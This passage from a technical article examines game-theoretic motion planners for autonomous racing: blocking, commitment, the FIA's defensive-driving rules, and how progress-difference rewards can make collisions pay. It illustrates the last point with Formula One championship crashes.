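Together these give μ_1 > α²μ_1, so α must be less than 1. Spica and colleagues note that a small enough α satisfies the conditions. The progress-difference reward has α = 1, just outside the range.

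The theorem's condition also excludes blocking that sacrifices progress, because red would give up progress to get in yellow's way only if the pull in its plan were stronger than the push. This fits the cancellation argument, since in an equilibrium of fixed plans neither drone sacrifices progress to hinder the other. When the planner does sacrifice progress to block, either its plans haven't settled or α is too large for the theorem. Visible blocking may not need much pull, because moving half a metre sideways over five metres of straight loses only about 2.5 centimetres of progress.

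### Nine hundred drone races

Spica and colleagues tested the planner in 900 simulated one-lap races, running each of six pairings from 150 starting positions. The track was three metres wide. The drone that started behind had a top speed of 0.6 metres a second, and the one ahead had a top speed of 0.5.

The experiments compared three ways of controlling a drone. The game-theoretic planner used the method above. A predictive controller optimised its own path in the same way, but assumed that the opponent would fly straight along the track at full speed. The third drone used a standard collision-avoidance program that reacts without planning ahead. It lost every race, whether it was the faster or slower drone, largely because it didn't anticipate bends and so didn't cut them.

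The races between the two planners are more informative because the planners differ only when the drones interact. When the game-theoretic drone was slower, it held its initial lead in the vast majority of races. It moved sideways across the track to block, especially on the last straight. The faster drone's planner predicted that the slower drone would carry straight on regardless of collisions, so the faster drone often had to make room to respect its own distance limit. Blocking a drone that ignored this limit would have risked a crash.

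When the speeds were reversed, the game-theoretic drone overtook in only about 30% of races. Spica and colleagues explain that it planned as if the drone ahead were using the same planner and would block, so it moved further sideways than it needed to. In a separate test with real drones, both using the game-theoretic planner, one repeatedly planned to pass and sometimes predicted that the other would move across to block it. Neither could overtake because the room was too small.

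The 30% figure also makes the defensive result less impressive, because it means that a slower drone with no model of reactions kept its lead in about 70% of races. Leading on this narrow track was therefore a large advantage in itself. Spica and colleagues did not race two ordinary predictive controllers against each other, which would have measured that advantage, and they did not race their planner with α set to zero. Their results show that the whole method defends well, but some of the benefit may come from better forecasts of the opponent, as in the races of Papuc and colleagues, rather than from the term that rewards getting in its way.

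### The same reward with and without reactions

*Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories for Competitive Racing with iLQGames* offers a cleaner comparison because it keeps the cost function the same and changes only whether the planner accounts for reactions. Each car's cost at the end of the horizon falls with its own progress and rises with its opponent's. One version of the planner looks for an open-loop equilibrium, in which each car commits to a fixed sequence of commands. The other looks for a feedback equilibrium, in which each car commits to a rule for responding to both cars' positions. With feedback rules, where a car goes now affects its opponent's later commands, so the opponent's progress no longer cancels out of the car's planning problem.

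On a simulated straight, the leading car started 50 metres ahead at its top speed of 30 metres a second, and the car behind started at 40. The car behind assumed that the leader would continue straight at constant speed, and its collision penalty was ten times the leader's. Each row of the table averages 260 simulations. The recorded time ends when the faster car has passed and is 20 metres ahead.

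| How the leading car plans | Mean time to be overtaken | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed forecast of the opponent | 9.3 s | 12.7% |
| Open-loop equilibrium | 10.9 s | 0.4% |
| Feedback equilibrium | 14.4 s | 6.7% |

From many starting positions, the overtake took about eight seconds whether the leader used open-loop or feedback planning. The higher averages come from the races in which the leader held the other car up. In one example, where both leaders began from the same start, the open-loop leader moved slightly aside and let the other car through, while the feedback leader moved across and made it brake.

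The open-loop leader had no incentive to hinder its opponent, yet it was harder to pass than a leader with a fixed forecast, and it crashed far less often. It yielded less because it predicted that the car behind would avoid a collision. When the leader also accounted for its opponent's reactions, the average overtake took another 3.5 seconds, and collisions rose from 0.4% to 6.7%.

Those extra collisions seem to come from a mistaken model of the opponent. The feedback leader planned for the car behind to respond as the equilibrium prescribes, but that car relied on its constant-speed forecast. When both cars used feedback planning, the overtake still took 11.3 seconds on average and no simulation ended in a collision.

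The result also depended on the collision penalties. When both cars had the same penalty, the feedback leader delayed the other car by only 0.2 seconds more than the open-loop leader did. According to the paper, a larger weight on the opponent's progress makes the leader more aggressive, but by the cancellation argument, that can be true only of the feedback version.

### Learning how the gap will turn out

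Kim and colleagues account for the opponent's reactions through the terminal value, using the network they trained on about 1,800 games solved in advance. Their method is called implicit game-theoretic model predictive control (IGT-MPC).

The games started from random positions and speeds on an L-shaped track. Cars that are far apart don't affect each other, so Kim and colleagues recommend sampling starts that let the two interact. For each start, the solver from *A Sequential Quadratic Programming Approach* computed an equilibrium over 25 steps, and Kim and colleagues recorded the final gap. Each game gave two training examples, one from each car's side.

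Some starts had no solution because the cars couldn't avoid a collision. Kim and colleagues kept these in the data with a low score so that the network would learn to avoid such positions. The network's output is therefore mostly a predicted gap, but it also reflects the risk of a collision.

The network's eight inputs are the opponent's speed, direction, progress and sideways position, and the differences between the two cars on those four measures. It has two layers and 48 hidden units, which makes it small enough for the planner to evaluate many times in each planning step.

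On the track, red's planner looks 10 steps ahead and treats yellow's forecast path as fixed. It keeps red near a precomputed racing line, limits harsh steering and braking, and requires red to stay at least a set distance from yellow's forecast position. It gives the network both cars' states at step 10. Yellow's state comes from the forecast, but red's depends on the plan, so the planner can search for a final position from which the network predicts a large lead for red.

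The plain terminal value in the comparison races is s_i − ŝ_j, where s_i is the planner's own progress and ŝ_j is the opponent's forecast progress. Since ŝ_j is fixed, maximizing this value is the same as maximizing s_i alone. It gives the same score to every position across the width of the track. The learned value varies across the width, and in the plotted situations it favoured positions near the racing line.

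Kim and colleagues compute equilibria of fixed plans. If their training games used the cost function in *A Sequential Quadratic Programming Approach*, the opponent's progress had no influence on the solutions. Each car made as much progress as it could around the other, and neither gave any up to block. But the recorded gap still shows which starting positions leave the other car stuck behind. A planner that seeks out those positions can end up obstructing its opponent, even though no car in the training data did so on purpose.

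### The hundred-start races

Kim and colleagues raced every combination of the learned and plain values from 100 starting positions. The car that started in front had target speeds 10% lower than the other car's.

| Faster car | Slower car | Result for the faster car |
|---|---|---|
| Plain value | Plain value | Won about half the races |
| Plain value | Learned value | Lost every race, by 1.4 car lengths on average |
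| Learned value | Plain value | Won every race, by 8.1 car lengths on average |
| Learned value | Learned value | Won consistently, by about 6.5 car lengths on average |

Unlike the drone races, this experiment includes the baseline. A slower car with the plain value held off a faster one about half the time. Giving the slower car the learned value let it do so in every race. The learned value helped just as clearly with overtaking. When both cars had it, the faster car won.

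The comparison still changes two things at once. The learned value accounts for reactions and also covers 25 steps beyond the planner's 10, while the plain value stops at the end of the horizon. Some of what the network learned would help a car driving alone, such as favouring the racing line, although its training data didn't include that line's location. Racing the car with the learned value against one whose value was learned from 25 steps of solo driving would separate the two effects. Looking further ahead probably isn't the whole explanation, since both cars already followed a racing line and the car with the learned value won every race against the one with the plain value despite being slower.

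The conditions were also favourable, because each car received a noisy copy of its opponent's actual plan and raced on the one track that the network was trained on. Kim and colleagues note that the method hasn't yet been shown to work on other tracks or with more than two cars.

The racing results include leads and wins, but not how close the cars came to each other. The planner requires a minimum distance from the opponent's forecast position, but the forecast is noisy, so the real distance could be smaller. The drone results of Spica and colleagues also include final leads and flight paths but no clearance measurements.

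Planners with similar win rates can differ greatly in how often they win without colliding. Li and colleagues ended each test race when the car under test collided, and counted a win if that car had made more progress than both of its rivals by then. One predictive controller, EVO-MPCC, won 39 of its 42 races, but only one of those wins was free of collisions. Li and colleagues' own planner won 40 of 42, and none of those wins involved a collision.

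### Adding the opponent's progress instead

Kim and colleagues also tried their method on the intersection without traffic lights, where each car's reward is the two cars' combined progress. The plain terminal value becomes s_i + ŝ_j.

This plain sum has the same flaw as the plain difference. The forecast ŝ_j is fixed, so neither adding nor subtracting it changes the plan. A car using the "cooperative" sum and a car using the "competitive" difference would both maximise their own progress. The sign in front of the opponent's progress can affect the plan only if the planner models how the opponent will react.

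For the learned value, Kim and colleagues solved about 2,000 games for each of eight combinations of routes, such as one car going straight while the other turns left across it. Each game lasted 200 steps of 0.1 seconds. They found the equilibria by minimising a single function, the two cars' driving costs minus their total progress. This selects solutions that are good for the pair, which also determine which car goes first. The trained network then carries that order into the planner.

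They tested each combination from 100 starts. Both cars started at rest and shared their planned paths without delay. They counted a run as feasible if the planners always found a permissible plan, so that an emergency controller never had to brake.

| | Plain sum | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible runs, by route combination | 0–95% | 97–100% |
| Runs ending in gridlock, by route combination | 0–100% | 0% |

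The plain sum did well on two of the eight combinations, with 95% and 93% of runs feasible, but no more than 37% were feasible on any other. The worst case was two cars arriving from opposite directions and both turning left, where every run with the plain sum ended in gridlock. Each car kept advancing until neither could avoid the other by normal driving. The emergency controller then stopped them both, and neither could move without breaking the distance limit. With the learned value, 99% of runs in this case were feasible and none ended in gridlock.

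In one run that Kim and colleagues describe, a car going straight met a car turning left. Four seconds in, the network favoured a speed of 2 to 3 metres a second for the car going straight and 4 to 5 for the car turning. The car going straight held back, the other turned, and both were through after 12.5 seconds. Both cars used the same network, but they behaved differently because the input for each car described the situation from that car's side.

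As in the races, the learned value reflects events well beyond the planner's own horizon. That horizon is one second, while the training games lasted 20 seconds, and a car that plans only a second ahead may detect a conflict too late to brake. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a longer horizon could reduce the problem but would require more computing. They also found that the plain planner could still end in gridlock with a longer horizon, because planning further ahead doesn't determine which car should go first.

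## Blocking and who commits first

Racing drivers give up progress to block an opponent, but a car that plans against a fixed path of its opponent has no reason to. To work out when a planner would block, Liniger and Lygeros defined three versions of a two-car race and compared their equilibria.

### Three games

In each game, each car picks one path from a finite list, and the car that starts in front is the leader. A path that leaves the track scores −10, whatever the other car does. A path that stays on the track scores the car's progress in metres, or −1 if the cars collide and that car is liable for collisions. Because −1 is higher than −10, a car with no clean path left scores better by hitting its opponent than by leaving the track.

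In the sequential game, only the follower is responsible for avoiding a collision. The leader takes its fastest path as if it were alone, and the follower picks the best path that avoids the leader.

In the cooperative game, both cars are liable for a collision. The small table of straight and left paths shown earlier comes from this game. The name is a little misleading, since each car still maximises only its own progress and cooperates only in avoiding contact.

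The blocking game keeps both cars liable and adds a bonus w for whichever car is ahead at the end of the horizon.

The sequential and cooperative games often end the same way. Liniger and Lygeros prove that a leader who commits first takes its fastest path in both games if the follower can respond without a collision. The games differ only when that path would make a collision unavoidable for the follower. The leader in the cooperative game then chooses a slower path that lets the follower avoid a collision, while the leader in the sequential game still takes its fastest path.

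A crash can be a Nash equilibrium even when both cars are liable for it. In one of the paper's examples, two cars are on colliding paths, and if only one switches, it still crashes or leaves the track. Neither can improve its score alone, so both stay at −1, although a different pair of paths would give them 0.87 and 0.89.

### A block worked through

In the blocking example, yellow is close enough behind red to pass. Each car has three paths that stay on the track and a fourth that leaves it. The table omits the fourth path. Each entry shows red's progress and then yellow's, in metres and without the bonus.

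| | Yellow takes path 1 | Yellow takes path 2 | Yellow takes path 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red takes path 1 | 0.83, 0.81 | collision | 0.83, 0.86 |
| Red takes path 2 | 0.85, 0.81 | collision | collision |
| Red takes path 3 | 0.88, 0.81 | 0.88, 0.90 | collision |

Red's fastest path is path 3, which goes straight on. If red takes it, yellow's best reply is its own path 2, which takes it past red. Red's path 2 curves and obstructs both of yellow's faster paths, so yellow has to take path 1 and stays behind. Blocking reduces red's progress by 3 centimetres and yellow's by 9.

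If red is rewarded only for its own progress, it drives straight and yellow passes. In the blocking game, red scores 0.85 + w for blocking and 0.88 for driving straight, so if it commits first, it blocks once w reaches 0.03. Liniger and Lygeros set w to 0.5 here.

Red needs no bonus with the progress-difference reward. Suppose the penalties for collisions and for leaving the track stay the same, but any outcome with neither is now scored by the difference in progress.

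| Red commits to | Yellow's best reply | Red's gap |
|---|---|---|
| Path 1 | Path 3 | −0.03 m |
| Path 2 | Path 1 | +0.04 m |
| Path 3 | Path 2 | −0.02 m |

Red does best with path 2, the block. With the more general reward s_i − a·s_j, blocking beats driving straight when 0.09a > 0.03, which means when a is greater than one third.

The gap and the bonus encourage different blocks. A red car that maximises the gap never gives up more progress than yellow loses, but a large enough bonus makes red give up any amount to stay a centimetre in front. The gap also rewards some blocks that the bonus doesn't. If yellow's path 2 reached only 0.87 metres, red would stay ahead without blocking, so the bonus would give it no reason to leave the straight path. Under the progress-difference reward, red would still block, because blocking would increase its lead from 1 centimetre to 4.

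### Why the leader has to commit

The block fails if red can still change its path. Once yellow has chosen path 1, red does better by going straight, which gives it a lead of 7 centimetres instead of 4. If yellow expects that, it takes path 2 and passes. Red on path 3 and yellow on path 2 is a Nash equilibrium with or without the bonus, and also when the cars are rewarded for the difference in their progress.

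Liniger and Lygeros call this equilibrium unique, but their matrices contain another, with red on path 1 and yellow on path 3. If yellow is on path 3, both of red's other paths on the track end in a collision. If red is on path 1, yellow's path 2 ends in a collision and its path 1 is slower. The error doesn't affect their argument, since yellow also passes in this second equilibrium and both cars make less progress than in the one they name.

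The extra equilibrium matters more under the progress-difference reward because the cars prefer different equilibria. When each car is rewarded for its own progress, both prefer the equilibrium in which red goes straight. When they are rewarded for the gap between them, red still prefers that equilibrium, where it finishes 2 centimetres behind, but yellow prefers the other, where red finishes 3 centimetres behind. If each car drives its part of the equilibrium it prefers, both take path 3 and collide. The convention of choosing the equilibrium that favours the car in front would prevent this, but only if both planners follow it.

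The paper's Theorem 2 generalises the example. For a leader who commits first, the bonus changes nothing if the leader would stay in front anyway or cannot block. If the leader can block and would lose no more progress by doing so than the bonus is worth, it blocks. When neither car commits first, the outcome a committed leader would reach without the bonus is still a Nash equilibrium with it, however large the bonus. A block is a Nash equilibrium only if every faster path for the leader would hit the follower on the path the follower has chosen in reply.

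Blocking usually needs an asymmetry between the leader and the follower. The follower yields because it expects the leader to block, but once the follower has yielded, the leader usually has a reason not to block. Liniger and Lygeros note that a leader in the blocking game could gain by being untruthful, for instance by announcing a block and then driving straight.

Nobody announces paths in a real race. The car in front is still partly committed to its move, because a car that has moved across at speed can't return to its old line immediately. A planner can also assume that its opponent will adapt, as the drone planner of Spica and colleagues does through its sensitivity term. Wang, Wang and Talbot report that a similar term made their cars block and also make fake moves.

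### Five hundred simulated starts

Liniger and Lygeros simulated each game from 500 random starts, with the cars no more than 20 centimetres apart. Each run lasted 40 seconds, or about four laps. The cars were mechanically identical but had different driving styles, with the cautious one braking earlier for bends and coming out of them faster. In all three games the leader committed first. The bonus for staying ahead was 100, and a car covers only about a metre within the planning horizon, so the bonus outweighed any progress a car could make in that time.

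| | Sequential | Cooperative | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtakes | 113 | 857 | 414 |
| Runs with at least one overtake | 106 | 309 | 220 |
| Runs in which the starting leader finished ahead | 384 | 292 | 329 |
| Mean progress | 82.89 m | 82.49 m | 82.53 m |
| Collision probability, per thousand | 5.42 | 4.59 | 5.28 |

As intended, the bonus halved the number of overtakes compared with the cooperative game, and the starting leader kept the lead in 37 more runs. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in sixty.

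The sequential leader held its place best, even though it had no reward for blocking and no model of the car behind. It drove its fastest line, and the follower had to avoid hitting it. The sequential and cooperative leaders have the same own-progress reward, so the difference between 384 and 292 comes entirely from who is liable for a collision. In this simulation, liability affected who stayed in front more than rewarding position did.

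Which style won also depended on liability. The cautious car won 344 of the 500 runs in the sequential game, 88 in the cooperative game and 193 in the blocking game. According to Liniger and Lygeros, the track layout let the cautious car, but not the aggressive one, prevent nearly all overtakes when it could ignore the car behind.

The collision figures are much weaker evidence. The sequential game had the most collisions, as expected when the leader ignores the risk, and the paper reports that they were also deeper. But its collision rate was only 18% above the cooperative game's and 3% above the blocking game's. The paper also doesn't define the unit. The rate can't be a share of runs, because 5.42 per thousand would be 2.7 of the 500 runs. If it is a share of the simulation's 20-millisecond steps, the highest and lowest rates differ by about 17 seconds of contact in 20,000 seconds of racing.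 One long scrape fills dozens of steps, so a few incidents could account for much of that difference.

Some collisions also had causes outside the games. The controller that steered each car along its chosen path did not account for the other car, and Liniger and Lygeros say the racing was sometimes so tight that an error of less than a millimetre caused a collision. In the sequential game, the lead must also have changed at least ten times without counting as an overtake, because 394 runs had no overtake but the starting leader finished ahead in only 384.

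The collision rates therefore can't rank the three games by safety. However, the cooperative game produced more than seven times as many overtakes as the sequential game without a higher collision rate.

The simulation is best read as an early result about a model. Checking paths for collisions in the cooperative game took a third of a second on average and almost two minutes at worst, but the cars needed a new plan every 20 milliseconds. Newer planners, such as the one by Li and colleagues, are far faster. None of the three games used the progress-difference reward itself.

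### Legal and illegal blocks

Human racing allows blocking but limits how a driver may do it. Under the code of conduct in *Appendix L* (2026) from the FIA, world motorsport's governing body, a driver may change direction once to defend a position. A driver who moves off the racing line to defend and then back towards it before a corner should leave at least a car's width at the edge of the track. The code prohibits deliberately crowding another car off the track, and driving unnecessarily slowly or erratically. A driver who causes a collision can face penalties up to disqualification.

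Drivers and officials took some time to settle these limits. Autosport reported that the FIA first said Formula 1 drivers could not return to the racing line after defending, then allowed it for the 2012 season if they left room. In 2016, Max Verstappen's defence against Lewis Hamilton in Japan prompted an argument about changing direction under braking. *FIA clarifies rules on defensive manoeuvres* (2016) describes the more specific guidance drivers then received.

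The FIA's *Driving Standards Guidelines* (2026) for Formula 1 are stricter about timing. Once the defending car has started to slow down, it may not change direction except to follow the racing line. A car overtaking on the inside is entitled to room if its front axle is at least level with the other car's mirror before and at the apex, and if it is under control and can stay on the track. On the outside, its front axle has to be ahead of the other car's at the apex. When the overtaking car is entitled to room, the defender is responsible for avoiding a collision. The guidelines also state the general principle that "defending a position unfairly or dangerously is not acceptable". The stewards, who judge incidents, take the guidelines into account but aren't bound by them.

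These rules fit the logic of commitment quite well. Roughly, they let the leader choose its path first but not change it after the follower has chosen. A leader who moves across early leaves the follower time to choose another path. But if yellow has already committed to its path 2 when red swings onto the blocking curve, the two collide, as the table shows.

The one-move limit also stops the endless dodging in the earlier example where yellow can attack on either side and red can cover either side. Red may follow yellow's first switch but not its second, so yellow can get past with a feint.

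By these standards, red's curve in the worked example is probably legitimate racing, as long as red makes it before braking and before yellow has earned room alongside. A second swerve, a late move under braking and a push towards the grass are faults. The progress-difference reward doesn't distinguish legitimate moves from faults, so another part of the planner has to.

### Putting the rules into a planner

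*Hierarchical Control for Cooperative Teams in Competitive Autonomous Racing* (Thakkar, Samyal and colleagues, 2022) combines a relative reward with limits of this kind. When cars have no teammates, each one minimises its own finishing time minus the average finishing time of its rivals. A car may change lanes only a fixed number of times on a straight, which stops a leader from swerving so much that nobody can safely attempt a pass. The car behind must also keep a larger distance than the car in front.

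Counting lane changes is awkward for planners that improve a path by small adjustments, because the count jumps from one whole number to the next. Thakkar and colleagues therefore apply the rules in a coarse game played over lanes and checkpoints, and a second planner turns the result into steering and speed. They also point out that teams give drivers another reason to block. A driver in second place might slow down to hold up the car in third so that a teammate in fourth can pass it.

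*Fair Play in the Fast Lane* (2025) models sportsmanship in a racing game by adding the one-move rule and the duty to leave enough space. It compares attackers and defenders that follow these rules with ones that ignore them, and finds that knowing the rules changes a car's strategy.

*Regulation-Aware Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Autonomous Racing* (Prignoli, Borrelli and colleagues, 2025) shows more clearly how much that knowledge can matter. In the paper, the attacker gains the right of way when it is within two car lengths of the defender and at least half a car's width to one side. The defender then has to leave up to one and a half car widths on that side, if that much room was there at the time. The attacker remains responsible for avoiding a collision throughout.

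This is close to the sequential game plus a duty to leave room. Prignoli and colleagues did not make the defender avoid collisions too, because an attacker could then force the defender off the racing line. The 857 overtakes in the cooperative game, where the leader made room for the follower, are consistent with that concern. In Formula 1, by contrast, responsibility for avoiding a collision passes to the defender once the attacker has earned priority.

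In 100 simulated attempts, the attacker could accelerate harder than the defender, which always obeyed the rule. An attacker that took the rule into account completed the pass in 96% of cases, compared with 29% for one that assumed a fixed path for the defender. The second attacker gave up where the racing line crosses the track because it predicted that the defender would follow the line across and close the gap, even though the rule had already guaranteed that space. The defender was only following its racing line, so the experiment doesn't show how well the rule would restrain a car that was trying to block.

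Some racing etiquette is hard to write down. Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line*, about the company's racing agent, explains that nobody has precisely defined the norms of sportsmanship. The agent could detect that it had touched another car, but not whether it was to blame or whether the contact was bad enough for a penalty, which stewards decide in human racing.

Engineers can train a car to block without such rules. In *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Guided Model Predictive Control for Preventing Overtakes in Autonomous Racing*, Xi, Liao and Ersal (2026) rewarded a simulated car for its own progress and for the size of its lead, and penalized it separately for colliding and for leaving the track. They tested it on a real circuit's layout against an opponent with more grip. In four of the nine sections, an ordinary planner already kept the opponent behind because the planner's fastest line occupied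 the space the opponent needed to pass.

In the other five, the trained car stayed ahead for 14.6 seconds on average, compared with 8.8 for the ordinary planner. It held the inside line, pushed the opponent towards the outside of the track and often slowed early before a corner, which made the opponent brake too. The opponent covered about 33 metres less in 20 seconds. In one section the trained car did worse, and the opponent got past after 6.3 seconds instead of 8.8.

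It is hard to say whether stewards would accept this driving. Holding the inside line is ordinary defence. Slowing early to make a faster car brake could break the rule against driving unnecessarily slowly, depending on how much and where the car slows. Pushing a rival outwards becomes an offence at the edge of the track. Xi and colleagues leave limits on unsafe or excessive blocking to future work. They report how long the car held its place and how much of its tyres' grip it used, but not how often it collided.

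## What a collision is worth

Liniger and Lygeros assume that a racing car "has no benefit from causing a collision", and they enforce this in their games by scoring every collision at −1. A planner that maximises only the gap instead rates a crash by the gap it leaves, which can be larger than the gap at the end of a clean race.

### When a crash pays

Suppose red has reached 40 metres and yellow 38, and yellow is faster. If both drive without colliding to the end of the horizon, red reaches 60 metres and yellow 63. If they collide now and both stop for good, they stay at 40 and 38.

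| Red's reward | Clean race | Crash now |
|---|---|---|
| Own progress | 60 | 40 |
| Progress difference | −3 | 2 |
| Win-or-lose | Red loses | Red wins |

In the crash, red loses 20 metres of progress and yellow loses 25. Red's reward therefore falls by 20 if it is based on red's own progress, but rises by 5 if it is based on the progress difference. Red also does better by crashing under the win-or-lose reward, if the order at the moment of the crash counts as the finishing order.

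In general, let d be the gap at which a crash would freeze the two cars, g the gap at the end of a clean race, and c any further cost of the crash to red, converted into metres. Red gains by crashing when

d − c > g.

In the example, 2 − c is greater than −3 for any cost below 5 metres.

If c is zero, a crash that changes the final gap always benefits one of the cars, because the game is zero-sum. The car that benefits is usually a leader about to lose its place. But a car that is 2 metres behind and expects to drop 10 metres behind would also gain, if its rival is still close enough to hit.

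A crash that stops only the rival is worth more. If red drives on at 5 metres a second while yellow stands still for 10 seconds, the gap grows by 50 metres. The planner counts only the part of this gain that falls within its planning horizon. That is 5 metres for a one-second horizon and all 50 for a ten-second horizon, so a penalty of 20 metres could prevent the crash with the shorter horizon but not with the longer one.

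Red usually can't choose which car stops. If the crash is as likely to stop only red as only yellow, and the cars are equally fast, the possible 50-metre gain and 50-metre loss cancel on average, so the crash is again worth about d. With the own-progress reward, red would lose 50 metres in one case and gain nothing in the other, so the crash would lower its reward on average.

### Penalties inside and outside the subtraction

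An engineer might try to prevent this by taking 100 metres off each car's progress after a collision. If the planner then subtracts one score from the other, the penalty disappears:

(s_i − 100) − (s_j − 100) = s_i − s_j.

The same happens with a penalty of any size, because it is a loss the two cars share.

For the full penalty to count, the planner has to subtract it after taking the difference:

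R_i = s_i − s_j − c if the cars collide, and s_i − s_j otherwise.

The separate collision penalty that Xi and colleagues gave their blocking car works this way. If both cars lose c in a collision, their rewards add up to −2c, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Some programs store only red's reward and use its negative for yellow, which turns a penalty on red into an equal bonus for yellow.

Deducting the collision penalty c from one car's progress before taking the difference keeps the game zero-sum, but it has the same side effect. If red is at fault and loses 100 metres, yellow's reward rises by 100, so yellow has a reason to get hit, for instance by braking in front of red. Somebody also has to decide who was at fault.

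In the games of Liniger and Lygeros, the collision penalty of −1 replaces a car's whole score instead of being subtracted from it, so it deters contact only while clean paths score higher. If the score were the gap in progress between the cars, a car that expected to finish 1.5 metres behind would score −1.5 for driving cleanly and −1 for crashing. In their miniature races, a car covers only about a metre within the planning horizon, so a car that far behind could hardly reach its rival. At full size, where a horizon can cover hundreds of metres, it often could, so switching to this reward without changing the penalty would give cars that are falling behind a reason to crash.

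### A crash in the small game

The table below adapts the blocking example of Liniger and Lygeros to show what can happen without a collision penalty. It is not a result from their paper. Each entry is the score in metres for red, the car in front, which is the difference in progress or, after a collision, a frozen lead of 5 centimetres. Yellow's scores are the same with the opposite sign. The table omits paths that leave the track, since neither car would choose one.

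| | Yellow takes path 1 | Yellow takes path 2 | Yellow takes path 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red takes path 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 (crash) | −0.03 |
| Red takes path 2 | 0.04 | 0.05 (crash) | 0.05 (crash) |
| Red takes path 3 | 0.07 | −0.02 | 0.05 (crash) |

When a collision scored −1, red on path 3 and yellow on path 2 was an equilibrium, and yellow passed cleanly. Now the table has no equilibrium in which each car picks a single path. Red would switch to path 2 and hit yellow, since a 5-centimetre lead is better than a 2-centimetre deficit. Yellow would then do better to stay behind on path 1, and red would do better to go straight on path 3. Yellow would then switch back to path 2 to pass, which restarts the cycle.

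The game does have a mixed equilibrium, in which each car chooses its path at random with fixed probabilities. Red never does better on path 1 than on path 2, so it drops path 1. Against red's remaining two paths, yellow never does better on path 3 than on path 2, so it drops path 3. Each car then has two paths left and must choose between them with probabilities that make the other car's two paths equally good on average.

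Let p be the probability that red takes path 2. Yellow's two paths are equally good when

0.04p + 0.07(1 − p) = 0.05p − 0.02(1 − p),

which gives p = 0.9. Let q be the probability that yellow takes path 1. Red's two paths are equally good when

0.04q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.07q − 0.02(1 − q),

which gives q = 0.7. The cars crash when both take path 2, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%.

Red leads by 4.3 centimetres on average, whereas in the clean equilibrium it finished 2 centimetres behind. Much of the improvement comes from races without contact. In 63% of cases red blocks and yellow stays behind, because trying to pass might end in a crash.

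Whether red and yellow crash depends on which commits first. If red commits first, it takes path 2, yellow stays behind on path 1, and they never crash. If yellow commits first, path 1 would leave it 7 centimetres behind, while on either of its other paths red will hit it, which freezes the gap at 5 centimetres. Yellow therefore does best by choosing one of those other paths, and they always crash.

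Now suppose each car also receives a penalty P for a collision, subtracted after the difference is taken. Red gets −0.02 if it is passed and 0.05 − P if it collides, so the clean equilibrium returns once P reaches 0.07. This is the general condition with d = 0.05 and g = −0.02. Above 0.07, red strictly prefers to let yellow pass. Once P reaches 0.08, red on path 1 and yellow on path 3 is also an equilibrium again.

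A penalty that is too small makes crashes more frequent. With P = 0.05, red blocks with probability 0.6 and yellow tries to pass with probability 0.6, so they crash 36% of the time. With P just below 0.07, they crash about 53% of the time. The penalty makes blocking less attractive to red, so in equilibrium yellow tries to pass more often, which increases crashes even though red blocks less often.

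These percentages apply to a small table and aren't forecasts for a race track. Real planners mostly choose one path instead of randomising, so they might cycle between paths or settle on an outcome that depends on their first guess. The 5-centimetre lead is an assumption, but its exact size isn't critical. Red has a reason to crash instead of letting yellow through on path 2 whenever the crash would freeze the gap with red ahead, level or less than 2 centimetres behind.

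### When the damage is deterrent enough

Real crashes harm both sides by wrecking cars, injuring drivers and ending races, so a sensible racer would avoid them whatever the reward for being ahead. This is a good reason for the assumption that Liniger and Lygeros make. In the small game, their penalty turns a frozen lead of 0.05 into a score of −1. That is a loss of 1.05 metres for red, fifteen times the 0.07 needed.

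But much of the cost of a crash is lost progress, and any loss that both cars share cancels out. Only the remaining costs, such as repairs, injuries and missed races, can serve as c, and they affect a planner only if an engineer has included them in its reward.

The loss from a crash also has to exceed the gain, d − g, and whether it does depends on the situation. The same damage may outweigh a lead of 5 metres but not one of 50. Missing the next race is a serious loss in the middle of a season but no loss after the final race.

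### Four championships

Formula One has some real cases of a frozen gap, although the gap is in championship points. The driver with the most points over a season is champion, so near the end the title works much like a win-or-lose reward. If both contenders retire from a race, neither scores, and the gap between them stays the same.

| Race | Points before the race | Champion if neither scored | Stopped by the collision | Ruling |
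|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan 1989 | Prost 76, Senna 60 | Prost | Prost | Stewards disqualified Senna for missing the chicane |
| Japan 1990 | Senna 78, Prost 69 | Senna | Both | The result stood |
| Australia 1994 | Schumacher 92, Hill 91 | Schumacher | Both | Stewards called it a racing incident |
| Europe 1997 | Schumacher 78, Villeneuve 77 | Schumacher | Schumacher | Stewards called it a racing incident; the FIA later removed Schumacher from the standings |

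In 1989, Ayrton Senna had to win both remaining races to be champion. Before the first of them, his teammate Alain Prost told the team that this time he would not give way to Senna. When Senna tried to pass on the inside at a chicane, Prost turned in, and the two cars slid to a halt with their wheels locked together. Prost got out, but Senna restarted with a push from the marshals, changed a damaged front wing and finished first. The collision alone would not have decided the title, but Senna was then disqualified, which made Prost champion. People still argue over who caused the crash.

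A year later Senna was ahead on points and Prost made the better start. Senna went for the inside at the first corner and they collided, which put both out of the race and made Senna champion. In 1991 he said the move was deliberate revenge for 1989. James Hunt, a former champion, disputed that this was an admission that Senna had pushed Prost off. Senna was also angry that officials had refused to move his starting place to the cleaner side of the track, so the points were not his only motive.

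Michael Schumacher was leading the last race of the 1994 Formula One season when he ran wide and hit a wall. Damon Hill tried to pass at the next corner, Schumacher turned in, and the collision broke Hill's suspension. Schumacher won the title by a point. He always said it was an accident, but Hill later accused him of doing it on purpose.

Schumacher led the championship by one point again in 1997. With 22 laps left, Jacques Villeneuve braked later and drew ahead on the inside, and Schumacher turned into the side of his car. This time only Schumacher retired from the race. Villeneuve finished third in a damaged car and won the championship by three points. He later said that he would not have made the corner without Schumacher's push. If he was right, Schumacher misjudged both which car would survive a crash and g, the result he would have had without one.

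The stewards treated the 1997 collision as an accident, but the next day the FIA summoned Schumacher to a hearing, as Atlas F1's *Schumacher to face FIA council* (1997) reported. The FIA found that he had turned into Villeneuve deliberately. According to Atlas F1's *Schumacher loses his second place; Williams and McLaren cleared* (1997), he lost second place in the championship but kept his race results, and his team, Ferrari, kept its points. The Independent's *Motor Racing* noted that he escaped a ban and a fine, and called the punishment pointless.

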